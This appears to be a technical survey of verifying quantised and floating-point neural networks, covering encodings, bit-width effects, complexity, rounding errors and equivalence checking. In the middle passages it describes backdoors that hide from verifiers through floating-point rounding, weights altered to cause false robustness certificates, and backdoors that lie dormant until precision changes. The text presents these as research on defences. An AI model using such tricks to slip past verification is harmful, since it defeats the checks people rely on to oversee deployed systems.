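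The variables must also have enough bits to hold the sums. The product of two B-bit numbers can need 2B bits, and adding k products can need another log₂ k bits. With 8-bit numbers and 784 inputs, that comes to 26 bits.

The order of the additions mattered more. Hardware normally adds the products one at a time to a running total, in a chain of hundreds of additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into halves, the halves into quarters, and so on, which gives a tree about ten levels deep for 784 inputs. Whole-number addition without overflow gives the same total in any order, so the formula still describes the hardware exactly, but the tree was far easier for solvers to handle.

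### Results on handwritten digits

Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on MNIST, then rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. The 890 neurons they report include 784 input pixels and 10 outputs. They checked the first 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level for the first 200 and by two for the rest, with a limit of 16 hours per check.

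Of the four SMT solvers tested, only Boolector could handle even the 6-bit network. Its median time at 6 bits was 3 hours 25 minutes with the additions arranged in a chain, and it timed out at every higher width. Arranging the additions in a tree cut the 6-bit median to 18 minutes and made the higher widths feasible.

To see whether proofs carry over, they also verified the full-precision network with Reluplex, a verifier that works in real arithmetic. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, so the percentages in the table are based on the other 244.

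| Bits | Median time | Accuracy | Robust | Robust only at full precision | Robust only after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full precision | – | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

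At 6 bits, a proof about the full-precision network would have been wrong about the quantised one for a quarter of the images. The 6-bit network was only 73.4% accurate, so it probably misclassified most of those images even without any change to the pixels, and an ordinary test would have caught these errors. The gap between accuracy and robustness was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points at every bit width, including full precision.

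The results at 9 and 10 bits are a better argument for verifying the quantised network directly. Accuracy was about as high as at full precision, yet the verdicts still differed on two of 244 images, one in each direction. Even at 10 bits, then, a proof about the full-precision network does not automatically carry over to the quantised one.

Counterexamples found on the full-precision network did not always work on the quantised one either. At 10 bits, about 20 images were vulnerable in both networks, and for a fifth of them the full-precision attack failed on the quantised network. At 7 bits, it failed for one image (6%). Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that attacks at higher precision have to be more targeted, although counts this small are weak evidence of a trend.

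A gradient attack designed for quantised networks did fairly well, missing no vulnerable images at 10 bits and about one in ten at 7 bits. When it finds an adversarial example, it is also much faster than a verifier that takes hours, but it failed more often on the low-bit networks that people most want to use.

On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy, the exact method proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every check timed out.

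### Robustness that comes and goes with the bit width

A proof at 4 bits does not also cover 5, 6 or 8 bits, as the two-weight classifier from the first section shows. Its weights are 0.45 and −0.60, and at x1 = 1 its full-precision boundary lies at x2 = 0.75. The table shows where rounding the weights puts the boundary, and whether the class stays the same across each of two ranges of x2, with x1 = 1.

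| Bits | Boundary at x1 = 1 | x2 from 0.65 to 0.73 | x2 from 0.74 to 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | robust | not robust |
| 3 | 0.667 | not robust | robust |
| 4 | 0.714 | not robust | robust |
| 5 | 0.733 | robust | robust |
| 6 | 0.742 | robust | not robust |
| Full precision | 0.750 | robust | not robust |

In the first range, the 2-bit and 5-bit versions always pick class A, as the original does, but the 3-bit and 4-bit versions switch to B partway through. Someone who proved the 2-bit version robust and then upgraded to 4 bits for safety would lose that robustness. In the second range, the network is vulnerable at 2 and 6 bits but not at 3, 4 or 5.

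The cause is the direction of rounding. At 2 bits the weight 0.45 is 0.75 steps, so it rounds up to 1, which moves the boundary far to one side. At 3, 4, 5 and 6 bits it is 2.25, 5.25, 11.25 and 23.25 steps, so it rounds down, and the boundary approaches 0.75 from the other side. Adding bits eventually brings the boundary closer to the original, but it can cross the region that matters on the way.

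Rounding the activations alone can have the same effect. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input and four hidden neurons whose weights are exact with one, two or three bits after the binary point. For an input of 1.5 that can vary by up to 1, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust and the version with two is not. For an input of 4.5 that can vary by up to 2, only the version with two is robust. Even a single number's rounded value can fall and then rise as fractional bits are added, as when 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

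The trained MNIST network behaved like this too. Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10, and others were open to attack at 7 bits but robust at 8. The share of robust images never fell as the bit width increased, so the usual advice that more bits are safer holds on average but not for every input. Because a proof of local robustness is about an individual input, each deployed bit width needs its own proof.

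### The student-grades test

The same encoding can express properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict mathematics scores from 0 to 100 on a public dataset of 1,000 students. Its inputs include gender, the parents' education, lunch plans and whether the student took a preparation course. In the data, the mean score is 63.63 for women and 68.73 for men.

The property concerns "twins", two students who differ only in gender. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each twin, and is satisfied by any pair whose predicted scores differ by more than β. The researchers raised β until no such pair existed, which gives the largest gap the network can produce.

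| Bits | Mean test error | Largest gap between twins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The test error hardly changed and was highest at 10 bits, but the largest gap grew from 15 to 22 points as the number of bits decreased (the paper's text gives 21 for the 6-bit network). A developer who looked only at the test error would have had no reason to avoid 6 bits.

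The gap is a worst case over all possible twins, so it can be large even if most pairs get similar scores. The experiment covers one small network and gives no figure for full precision, so it doesn't show how much of the 15-point gap at 10 bits comes from quantisation. The network has only a few inputs, all discrete, so the researchers could probably have tried every combination without a solver. The test is weak evidence about fairness, but it shows that a verifier can detect a change that doesn't show up in the average error.

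### Smaller formulas

Henzinger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 method, reduced the time per image from hours to seconds. They first pass ranges of values through the network to find the range each neuron can take in the region under test. Suppose each input of the neuron above can vary by up to 4 steps. The first input then lies between 6 and 14, and the second between 0 and 6, since inputs cannot be negative. The weighted sum therefore lies between 9·6 − 20·6 = −66 and 9·14 − 20·0 = 126.

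They use these ranges to simplify the formula in two ways. First, they remove if-then-else branches that can never apply. After the shift, this neuron's value is at most 7, so it cannot reach the cap of 63 and the formula does not need that branch. If the whole range were below zero, the output would always be 0 and the formula could drop the calculation. Second, they shorten the variables. Numbers from −66 to 126 fit into 8 bits, whereas by their count the older encoding would reserve 14.

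The remaining speed-up reuses multiplications. If one neuron multiplies an input by 3 and another multiplies the same input by 6, the second product is the first shifted by one bit. Repeated weights are common at low precision. With evenly spread 8-bit weights, two connections have the same weight about 0.4% of the time.

They tested a 6-bit MNIST network on 391 images with pixel changes of up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 grey levels. With the same SAT solver, the new encoding settled 318 images and the old one 115. The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, but each median covers only the images that method settled. The old encoding settled mostly the easy ones, so the true gain is probably larger.

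Branch removal and range analysis contributed far more than the other two speed-ups. With all four switched on, the researchers settled 318 images. That number fell to 88 without branch removal, 107 without range analysis, 315 without shorter variables and 316 without the reuse of multiplications. Dropping the shorter variables also reduced the total running time from 7.9 to 5.1 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that shortening variables and reusing multiplications tie variables together in ways that hinder Boolector's fast local search, which it tries before its slower complete method.

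These numbers may also come from a smaller network than the paper describes. Henzinger and colleagues report hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Zhang and colleagues reran the tool on the network supplied with that work, which they list as having only one hidden layer of 64, and got almost the same success rates, from 100% at one grey level to 55% at four. On their own network with layers of 64 and 32, the tool settled only 42% of the images at one grey level and none at four. The speed-up over the old encoding is real whichever network was used.

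### Integer programming

Zhang and colleagues replaced the bit-vector formula with integer linear programming, which is MILP with only whole-number variables. After rounding and clipping, a neuron's output rises in steps, one for each value it can take. Their tool, QVIP, gives each step a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on that step and 0 if not. Four linear constraints per neuron are enough. One makes exactly one variable 1, another sets the output to that step's value, and two keep the weighted sum between the step's edges.

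A 6-bit neuron can need 64 of these variables, but range analysis reduces the number here too. The neuron above needs only nine, because its output must be a whole number from 0 to 8 (QVIP rounds to the nearest step, so the upper end is 8, not 7).

On the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, QVIP running on a single thread settled 98% of the images for pixel changes of up to one grey level, compared with 42% for the bit-vector tool. At four grey levels, QVIP settled 20% and the bit-vector tool settled none. Where both tools finished, QVIP was about a hundred times faster. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else conditions slow the bit-vector solver down. They also ran QVIP with pixel changes of up to 30 grey levels, but no image was robust at that radius for the network they examined most closely, so the solver only had to find counterexamples, which is usually much easier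 than proving robustness.

QVIP also gave clearer evidence than the 2020 experiment that a network can lose robustness with little change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used quantisation-aware training, and one network's accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 97.1% from 4 to 10 bits, while its robustness improved greatly with more bits. In the 2020 experiment, the least robust network was also the least accurate.

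All these tools assumed a simpler form of quantisation than the one that engineers use. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, built the first verifier for the scheme in PyTorch, a widely used software library. There the scale factor can be any positive number, not just a power of two, and the grid can have a zero point. Their encoding also avoids the staircase variables. If z is the exact result and r the rounded one, it requires

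r − z ≤ 0.5 and z − r < 0.5

with r a whole number. One variable thus replaces up to 256 in an 8-bit neuron, although clipping still needs a few 0-or-1 variables.

The tool, EQV, uses the integer program only after trying two methods that need less computation. A gradient attack first looks for counterexamples, treating rounding as if it had no effect on the gradient. Range analysis then tries to prove the property. If the analysis fails, the ranges it computed still make the integer program smaller. Range analysis works well for small pixel changes and the attack for large ones.

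With five minutes per image and pixel changes of up to 4 grey levels, EQV left 3 of 100 images undecided on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. QVIP left all 100 undecided on a network of the same shape. Huang and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because QVIP cannot read PyTorch's format and had to run on a different network.

Their largest network has two hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 670,000 weights and biases. With 30 minutes per image, EQV reached these results:

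| Largest pixel change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| 12 | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

The result in the first row is impressive compared with what the tools of 2020 could do, but the second row shows how quickly the method stops working as the region grows. More computing power did not help much either. In a separate trial, running the solver on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

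Huang and colleagues also compared four networks before and after quantisation. If images the verifier left undecided count as robust, the full-precision networks were more robust to small pixel changes and the quantised ones to large changes. But the quantised networks had more undecided images, which may explain part of their apparent advantage on large changes.

As of late 2026, exact verifiers for multi-bit networks do not seem to handle networks much larger than this. A language model with 8 billion weights is more than ten thousand times larger. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) still describe current verification tools as working with idealised real numbers, even though rounding on real hardware can invalidate the resulting proofs.

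### How hard the problem is

In 2020, verification tools for quantised networks lagged well behind those for real arithmetic, and Henzinger and colleagues offered a theoretical reason. For real arithmetic and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. When the answer to a problem in NP is "yes", there is a short proof that can be checked quickly. Henzinger and colleagues proved that for quantised networks the problem can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

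The proof turns statements with "for every" and "there is" into verification problems. Take the statement "for every bit x there is a bit y that differs from x". Since x can be 0 or 1, the network uses two-bit numbers, with one bit for each case. One neuron always outputs 01, which lists the values of x. A second neuron can output any two bits, depending on the network's input, giving a choice of y for each x. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in every bit. An input that makes the second neuron output 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true.

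With 30 "for every" variables there are 2^30 cases, and each neuron needs about a billion bits. The problem is still short to write down because it only has to include the bit width as a number, and 1,073,741,824 has ten digits. The proof depends on this short description and on a specification that can compare individual bits.

Alsmann and colleagues examined these two factors separately. In the first row of the table, the network's weights are already stored at the bit width at which it runs. In the other rows, the input is a network with exact weights and a separate number giving the bit width at which to run it.

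| | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The last entry is also PSPACE-complete for floating-point numbers with a constant-width exponent. NEXPTIME is an even larger class, in which certificates can be exponentially long.

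The paper's theorems show that the complexity rises from NP to PSPACE only when the specification is bit-level and the width is stated separately. With bit-level specifications on an already quantised network, the problem stays in NP, so the paper's introduction is not quite right to attribute the higher complexity to the richer specification language alone.

The reason is the length of a counterexample. If the network is already stored in 8 bits, a counterexample consists of 8-bit numbers, and one can check it by running the network. If the problem gives the width only as a number, such as a billion, the counterexample may have a billion bits, which is no longer short compared with the problem. Alsmann and colleagues argue that with linear specifications, a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does.

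Verifying an ordinary robustness property of a 4-bit or 8-bit network is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying it for the full-precision original. The PSPACE result does not explain why the tools for such low-bit networks are slower. Henzinger and colleagues note that their specification language is more expressive than most practical properties require.

Two problems in the same class can still differ in difficulty in practice. A ReLU has two linear pieces, while an 8-bit activation can have 256 steps, so methods that exploit long linear pieces are little help with it. Fewer bits do not necessarily make verification easier. Jia and Rinard (2020), cited by Huang and colleagues, point out that verifiers for one-bit networks scaled even worse than those for real-valued ones.

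For some other architectures, the higher complexity does not depend on enormous numbers. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues studied graph neural networks in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025). These networks take as input a set of nodes with links between them, and each node repeatedly updates its values using those of its neighbours. Some also have a global readout, which lets every node use a sum over the whole graph. A typical property to verify is that any power plant the network classifies as essential has at least three substations.

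Without a global readout, verifying a quantised graph network is PSPACE-complete. With one, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME or its counterpart coNEXPTIME, depending on the property. The difficulty arises because a counterexample is a whole graph, with no limit on its size set in advance. It does not come from the bit width, since this analysis counts every bit towards the length of the problem. Restricting the search to graphs with a bounded number of nodes makes the problem NP-complete, which is provably easier than NEXPTIME-complete, but finding no counterexample then does not rule out a larger one.

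## From 2020: the gap between proofs in real arithmetic and deployed code

Most verifiers for full-precision networks ignore rounding. These networks run in floating point, which also rounds, though more finely than 8-bit arithmetic, so a proof can fail to cover the deployed program even without quantisation.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish a network from its interpretation, the arithmetic used to evaluate it. The same weights define different functions in real arithmetic, 32-bit floating point and 8-bit fixed point, and a property of one may not hold for the others. Verifiers that ignore rounding rely on the assumption that the real-valued and floating-point functions are practically the same. From 2020, researchers tested that assumption.

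### How the order of addition changes the result

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, and the hardware rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A classifier that picks class A when the sum is above 100.5, and class B otherwise, would pick B with the first order and A with the second.

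Real formats keep more digits but behave in the same way. In 64-bit floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The error can be far larger when large numbers cancel. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which is 0 when computed from left to right but 2020 if the two large numbers cancel first.

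A verifier therefore cannot rearrange floating-point sums as freely as fixed-point ones, and a sum of just ten products can be grouped in about 34 million ways. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, does not fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different results on different platforms. According to *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural-network computations, results also differ when software fuses several operations into one or schedules parallel work differently.

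Rounding can break even a property that is obvious from the formula. In real arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues show that it can decrease in 32-bit floating point. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, but at x = 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994. Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so adding 1 in the second denominator gives a result that is rounded up by enough to lower the quotient.

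### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) looks for false proofs from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on MILP. A continuity argument suggests that such proofs should exist. Suppose a network is robust at one input and does not give every input the same class. Because its scores change continuously, some input must have a smallest margin over the permitted region that is positive but arbitrarily small. A verifier that reasons correctly about real numbers must certify that input as robust, yet the slightest rounding error could change the network's decision.

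They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took 32 images from each dataset on which the verifier had proved the network robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the permitted region for an input that the network classified differently when run. They repeated this for five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Of the 320 combinations of image and method, 82 produced a counterexample to the verifier's claim, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.

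The method of computation made a large difference. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, out of 64 attempts. Plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor accounted for only 8. A proof could therefore hold for one PyTorch setting and fail for another with the same weights.

Jia and Rinard deliberately sought out borderline cases, so the overall rate of 26% does not estimate how often proofs about ordinary images are false. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose looser bounds leave some room for error. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. CROWN wrongly proved robustness only when they built the network themselves, and they found counterexamples for that network with all five methods of computation.

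Zombori and colleagues took this threat further. A company might ask an authority to verify a network that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers. They added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier so that changing one corner pixel shifted every prediction to the next digit. A rounding error inside the verifier's solver determined whether the verifier detected the switch.

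MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were open to attack, the same as for the original classifier, but the true figure was 100%. The error arose because the solver and the network added the same numbers in different orders, even though both used 64-bit floating point. In separate tests of the switch alone, three solvers missed it.

Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This leaves the accuracy at 98.11% but disrupts the exact cancellation the trick relies on. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the altered copies. In one copy where it survived, the verifier now detected it for 98.3% of the test images. An authority could approve the altered copy instead of the one submitted. However, the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible, which the defence does not address.

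### How often ordinary networks are affected

CROWN's result raises the possibility that a sufficiently cautious verifier can ignore rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a method that is cautious by design. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance in the input. If an input has margin m and

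m > L·ε

then no change of size up to ε can alter the decision. For the two-weight classifier, L is simply the length of the gradient, and m/L is the exact distance to the boundary. In deep networks the calculated L is usually much larger than necessary, which makes the check conservative.

Murray examined a certifier of this kind that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. It still issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used, 0.14 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample.

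Murray then altered the weights so that large constants cancelled in exact arithmetic but left their rounding errors behind. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal radius. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates. More certificates may be false, since the search does not try every input.

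The risk therefore depends mostly on who supplied the network. Rounding errors in an honestly trained 32-bit network are so small that a false proof at a normal radius is unlikely but possible. If the supplier might be hostile, a proof in real arithmetic gives little protection. Testing may not help either. Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues on backdoors that stay dormant until the network runs with a different summation order or precision.

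When Murray ran the three classifiers in 16-bit floating point, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits. The original versions of many language models are 16-bit, so the full-precision reference in a comparison can itself differ noticeably from the same network in real arithmetic.

### Bounding the rounding error

One remedy is to make the verifier allow for rounding. A verifier that tracks ranges can use outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives the range from 100 to 101, and adding 0.4 again gives 100 to 102. This range contains the exact answer, 100.8, but it is wider than necessary, and the excess builds up in a deep network.

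The rounding in the deployed network needs a separate allowance, because its order of addition may differ from the verifier's. A standard result in numerical analysis covers every order at once. Let u be the largest relative error of one operation, which is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit floating point. Unless numbers become too large or too small for the format, the error in a sum of n products is at most

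n·u·(sum of the products' absolute values)

For a sum of 784 products, the bound on rounding error is 0.005% of the sum of the products' absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic, but 38% in 16-bit arithmetic. The formula also explains the errors in the altered networks. Their huge terms cancel, so the sum stays small, but the rounding error grows with the sum of absolute values, which is enormous.

Murray builds bounds of this type into the Lipschitz check, which becomes

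m > L·ε + D

where D limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. It compares Murray's tool with DeepPoly, an established range-based verifier that can also account for rounding. The two tools certify regions of different shapes, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns for the same tool.

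| Images | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding to each product, and these allowances compound through the network. Murray's method adds one error term to the final margin and tightens that term by measuring how far the 32-bit network departs from a 64-bit run. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding on 64-bit networks, but both failed to certify anything on 16-bit networks.

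These are good results for 32-bit networks, and the check takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image. But the check covers standard rounding rules, not fused operations or special-purpose accelerators. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, which should reduce the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. A proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code.

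### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. Software verifiers can already analyse floating-point numbers in C programs, so in principle they can check a neural network written in C, where the code fixes the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers mainly from how they had built the programs or from exhaustive testing.

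With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. The rest were inconclusive. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The researchers help to develop ESBMC, but they left it unchanged for the study. PeSCo made the most dangerous mistakes, declaring 10 faulty programs safe. The tools also struggled to check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet ready for whole networks.

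The same study shows that the gap affects counterexamples as well as proofs. Some of the programs came from the annual verification contest, whose tools reason about real numbers. When the researchers translated the networks into C and reran the contest's counterexamples, none worked for 2 of 208 properties that the contest had found to be false. They had no comparable way to recheck the properties that the contest tools had proved true.

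### Fixing the order, or removing the rounding error

Developers can also make the program more predictable by using libraries that always perform operations in the same order, so that a network gives identical results on every run. *TAO* describes such libraries, which run more slowly and take more engineering work. A fixed order does not make a real-arithmetic proof valid, because the operations still round. But a verifier then has only one calculation to cover, and a test result on one machine holds on any other that follows the same order. *TAO* itself avoids the slowdown and extra work by accepting any result within a calculated tolerance. This can show that a computer ran the right network, but if the tolerance is wider than the margin, it does not establish the network's decision.

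Jia and Rinard suggest a neater solution, which is to quantise the network. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact product is a multiple of s₀·s₁, and so is any sum of products. Let E be the largest error that any implementation could make in the sum. If

s₀·s₁ > 2E

then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀·s₁ recovers the exact answer. In the two-weight classifier with 3-bit weights and inputs, the steps are 0.2 and 1/7, so valid scores lie about 0.029 apart. Rounding removes any error below 0.014, and 32-bit floating point makes errors far smaller than that. Every machine then computes the same function, whatever order it adds in.

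Proofs about the original network no longer apply after quantisation, but the quantised network is easier to define exactly. This benefit requires low-bit activations as well as low-bit weights, so the uncertainty about rounding remains with weight-only methods, such as that of Matos and colleagues.

### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation authorities face this problem when a developer trains a model on one computer and converts it to run on board an aircraft. Evidence about the trained model may not apply to the converted one if the number format or the order of operations changes. Conversion errors can be serious in ordinary software too. Manino and colleagues mention one that led to the loss of a $370 million rocket.

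The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways to show compliance with its concept of "learning assurance". In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

ED-324, the industry standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI, is still a draft. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which has so far published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft standard in 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026. Until the standard appears, developers have no final text from the committee on what they must show after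 converting a model.

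## From 2020: proving that two networks agree

A developer who has evidence about a full-precision network can apply it to the quantised copy by proving that the two agree. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note that agreement is comparatively easy to define, whereas it is hard to specify what a network should do in general. The original network serves as the specification, so the copy must reproduce even its mistakes.

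### Two definitions of agreement

Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region if they choose the same class for every input in it. They are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in the region. For a classifier, this usually means that no class score differs by more than ε.

Neither property implies the other. On the unit square, rounding the two-weight classifier from the first section to 3 bits changes no score by more than 0.05. The two versions are therefore 0.05-equivalent, but they choose different classes in the thin triangle between their boundaries. Conversely, doubling every score changes no decision, although it may change the scores by a large amount.

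Only top-1 equivalence is transitive. Suppose a developer rounds a network to 8 bits and later rounds the 8-bit version to 4. If each version always agrees with the one before it, the 4-bit version always agrees with the original. With ε-equivalence, the differences can add up. A score of 1.00 might become 1.04 and then 1.08, so two conversions that each satisfy a bound of 0.04 guarantee only a bound of 0.08 together. After k conversions, the guaranteed bound is kε.

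### Carrying a guarantee across

Suppose a verifier has proved that the original network chooses class c for every input in a region R. If the quantised network is top-1 equivalent to the original on R, then for every x in R

class chosen by the quantised network = class chosen by the original = c

and the quantised network is robust on R too. The same argument carries over any property that depends only on the chosen class, such as a rule that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards another aircraft. It does not carry over properties of the scores, such as a limit on how confident the network can be.

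By the margin rule, an ε bound on every class score also transfers robustness if the original network's margin exceeds 2ε throughout R. The verifier therefore has to prove more than ordinary robustness, which requires only a margin above zero. In the two-weight classifier, when x1 runs from 0.9 to 1.0 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.4, the smallest margin is 0.165 and 2ε is 0.10, so robustness carries over. Around the sample (1, 0.65), with each coordinate varying by 0.05, the smallest margin is 0.0075 and 2ε is 0.105, so the test fails. Quantisation does change the class at one corner of that region.

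If the original network always chooses class c on a region, proving top-1 equivalence there means proving that the quantised network always chooses c too. A developer who cares about one such region could therefore verify the quantised network directly. An equivalence proof is more valuable on a large region with several classes, where it would carry over many results from the original to the quantised network at once. But such a region contains decision boundaries, which rounding nearly always moves slightly. Teuber and colleagues concede that top-1 equivalence typically cannot hold on large parts of the input space, because compression changes a network's behaviour.

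Verifying that two networks agree is no harder, in complexity class, than verifying a property of one network. For ReLU networks in real arithmetic, finding a violation of either kind of equivalence is NP-complete. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved this for ε-equivalence, and the 2024 paper proved it for top-1 equivalence.

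### Checking every possible rounding

An early method, described in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (Murthy, Das and Islam, 2019), used an SMT solver to check whether any change of up to δ in each parameter could alter the output by more than ε. If no such change can, the result holds for every quantised copy whose parameters each differ from the original's by at most δ, not just for one particular copy.

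They also asked whether the class could change. Since some inputs near the boundary nearly always change class, they excluded inputs whose confidence was within σ of the 0.5 threshold, and looked for the smallest σ at which no remaining input changed class. Their solver, dReal, can handle curved functions such as the sigmoid, which turns a score into a confidence between 0 and 1. Its counterexamples may be spurious because it allows a small numerical tolerance.

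The test networks were tiny. One used a single neuron to predict a cat's sex from its height and weight. Two others used three hidden neurons to predict an Olympic athlete's sex from the same measurements, one with ReLUs and the other with no nonlinear function. For parameter changes of up to 0.01, the cat classifier was guaranteed to keep its predicted class only when its confidence was below 0.46 or above 0.55. For the athlete classifiers, these limits were about 0.36 and 0.67 with ReLUs, and 0.16 and 0.94 without them.

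These results suggest that the test is demanding. The cat classifier's largest parameter is about 3.5, so if all its parameters share one symmetric grid, it takes 9 bits to ensure that none moves by more than 0.01. The reported maximum changes in confidence are less reliable. For both athlete networks they fall when δ doubles, but a true maximum cannot fall as δ grows, so two rows of the table may be swapped.

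The method also treats every parameter as an unknown, which makes it impractical for networks with thousands of weights. And it proves more than most developers need, since they usually have one quantised copy whose weights they already know.

### Propagating the difference

In *ReluDiff* (2020), Paulsen, Wang and Wang followed the difference between two known networks through the layers. A simpler approach is to compute the range of each network's output separately and subtract one range from the other, but this works badly because it ignores that both networks receive the same input.

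Their running example includes a neuron that computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2 before its ReLU. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 2·x1 − 2·x2. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the original ranges from −2.1 to 1.9 and the rounded version from −2 to 2. Subtracting the ranges gives an error between −3.9 and 4.1. Subtracting the formulas first gives

(2·x1 − 2·x2) − (1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2) = 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2

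which lies between 0 and 0.2. The second interval is 40 times narrower.

The tool then passes the difference through the ReLU. If both versions of the neuron are certainly on, the difference is unchanged, and if both are certainly off, it becomes zero. If the state of either is uncertain, the ReLU may shrink the difference but cannot enlarge or reverse it, so the tool can extend the interval to include zero and continue. In the next layer, the difference again has an inherited part and a new part from that layer's rounding, as in the error formula from the first section. The tool now calculates both parts with intervals, so the result covers the whole region.

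A successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses linear bounds at uncertain ReLUs, which keep more information than plain intervals. If the final bound is too wide, either tool can split the region and try again. However, both require networks with the same structure, neither allows for rounded activations, and neither can settle every case.

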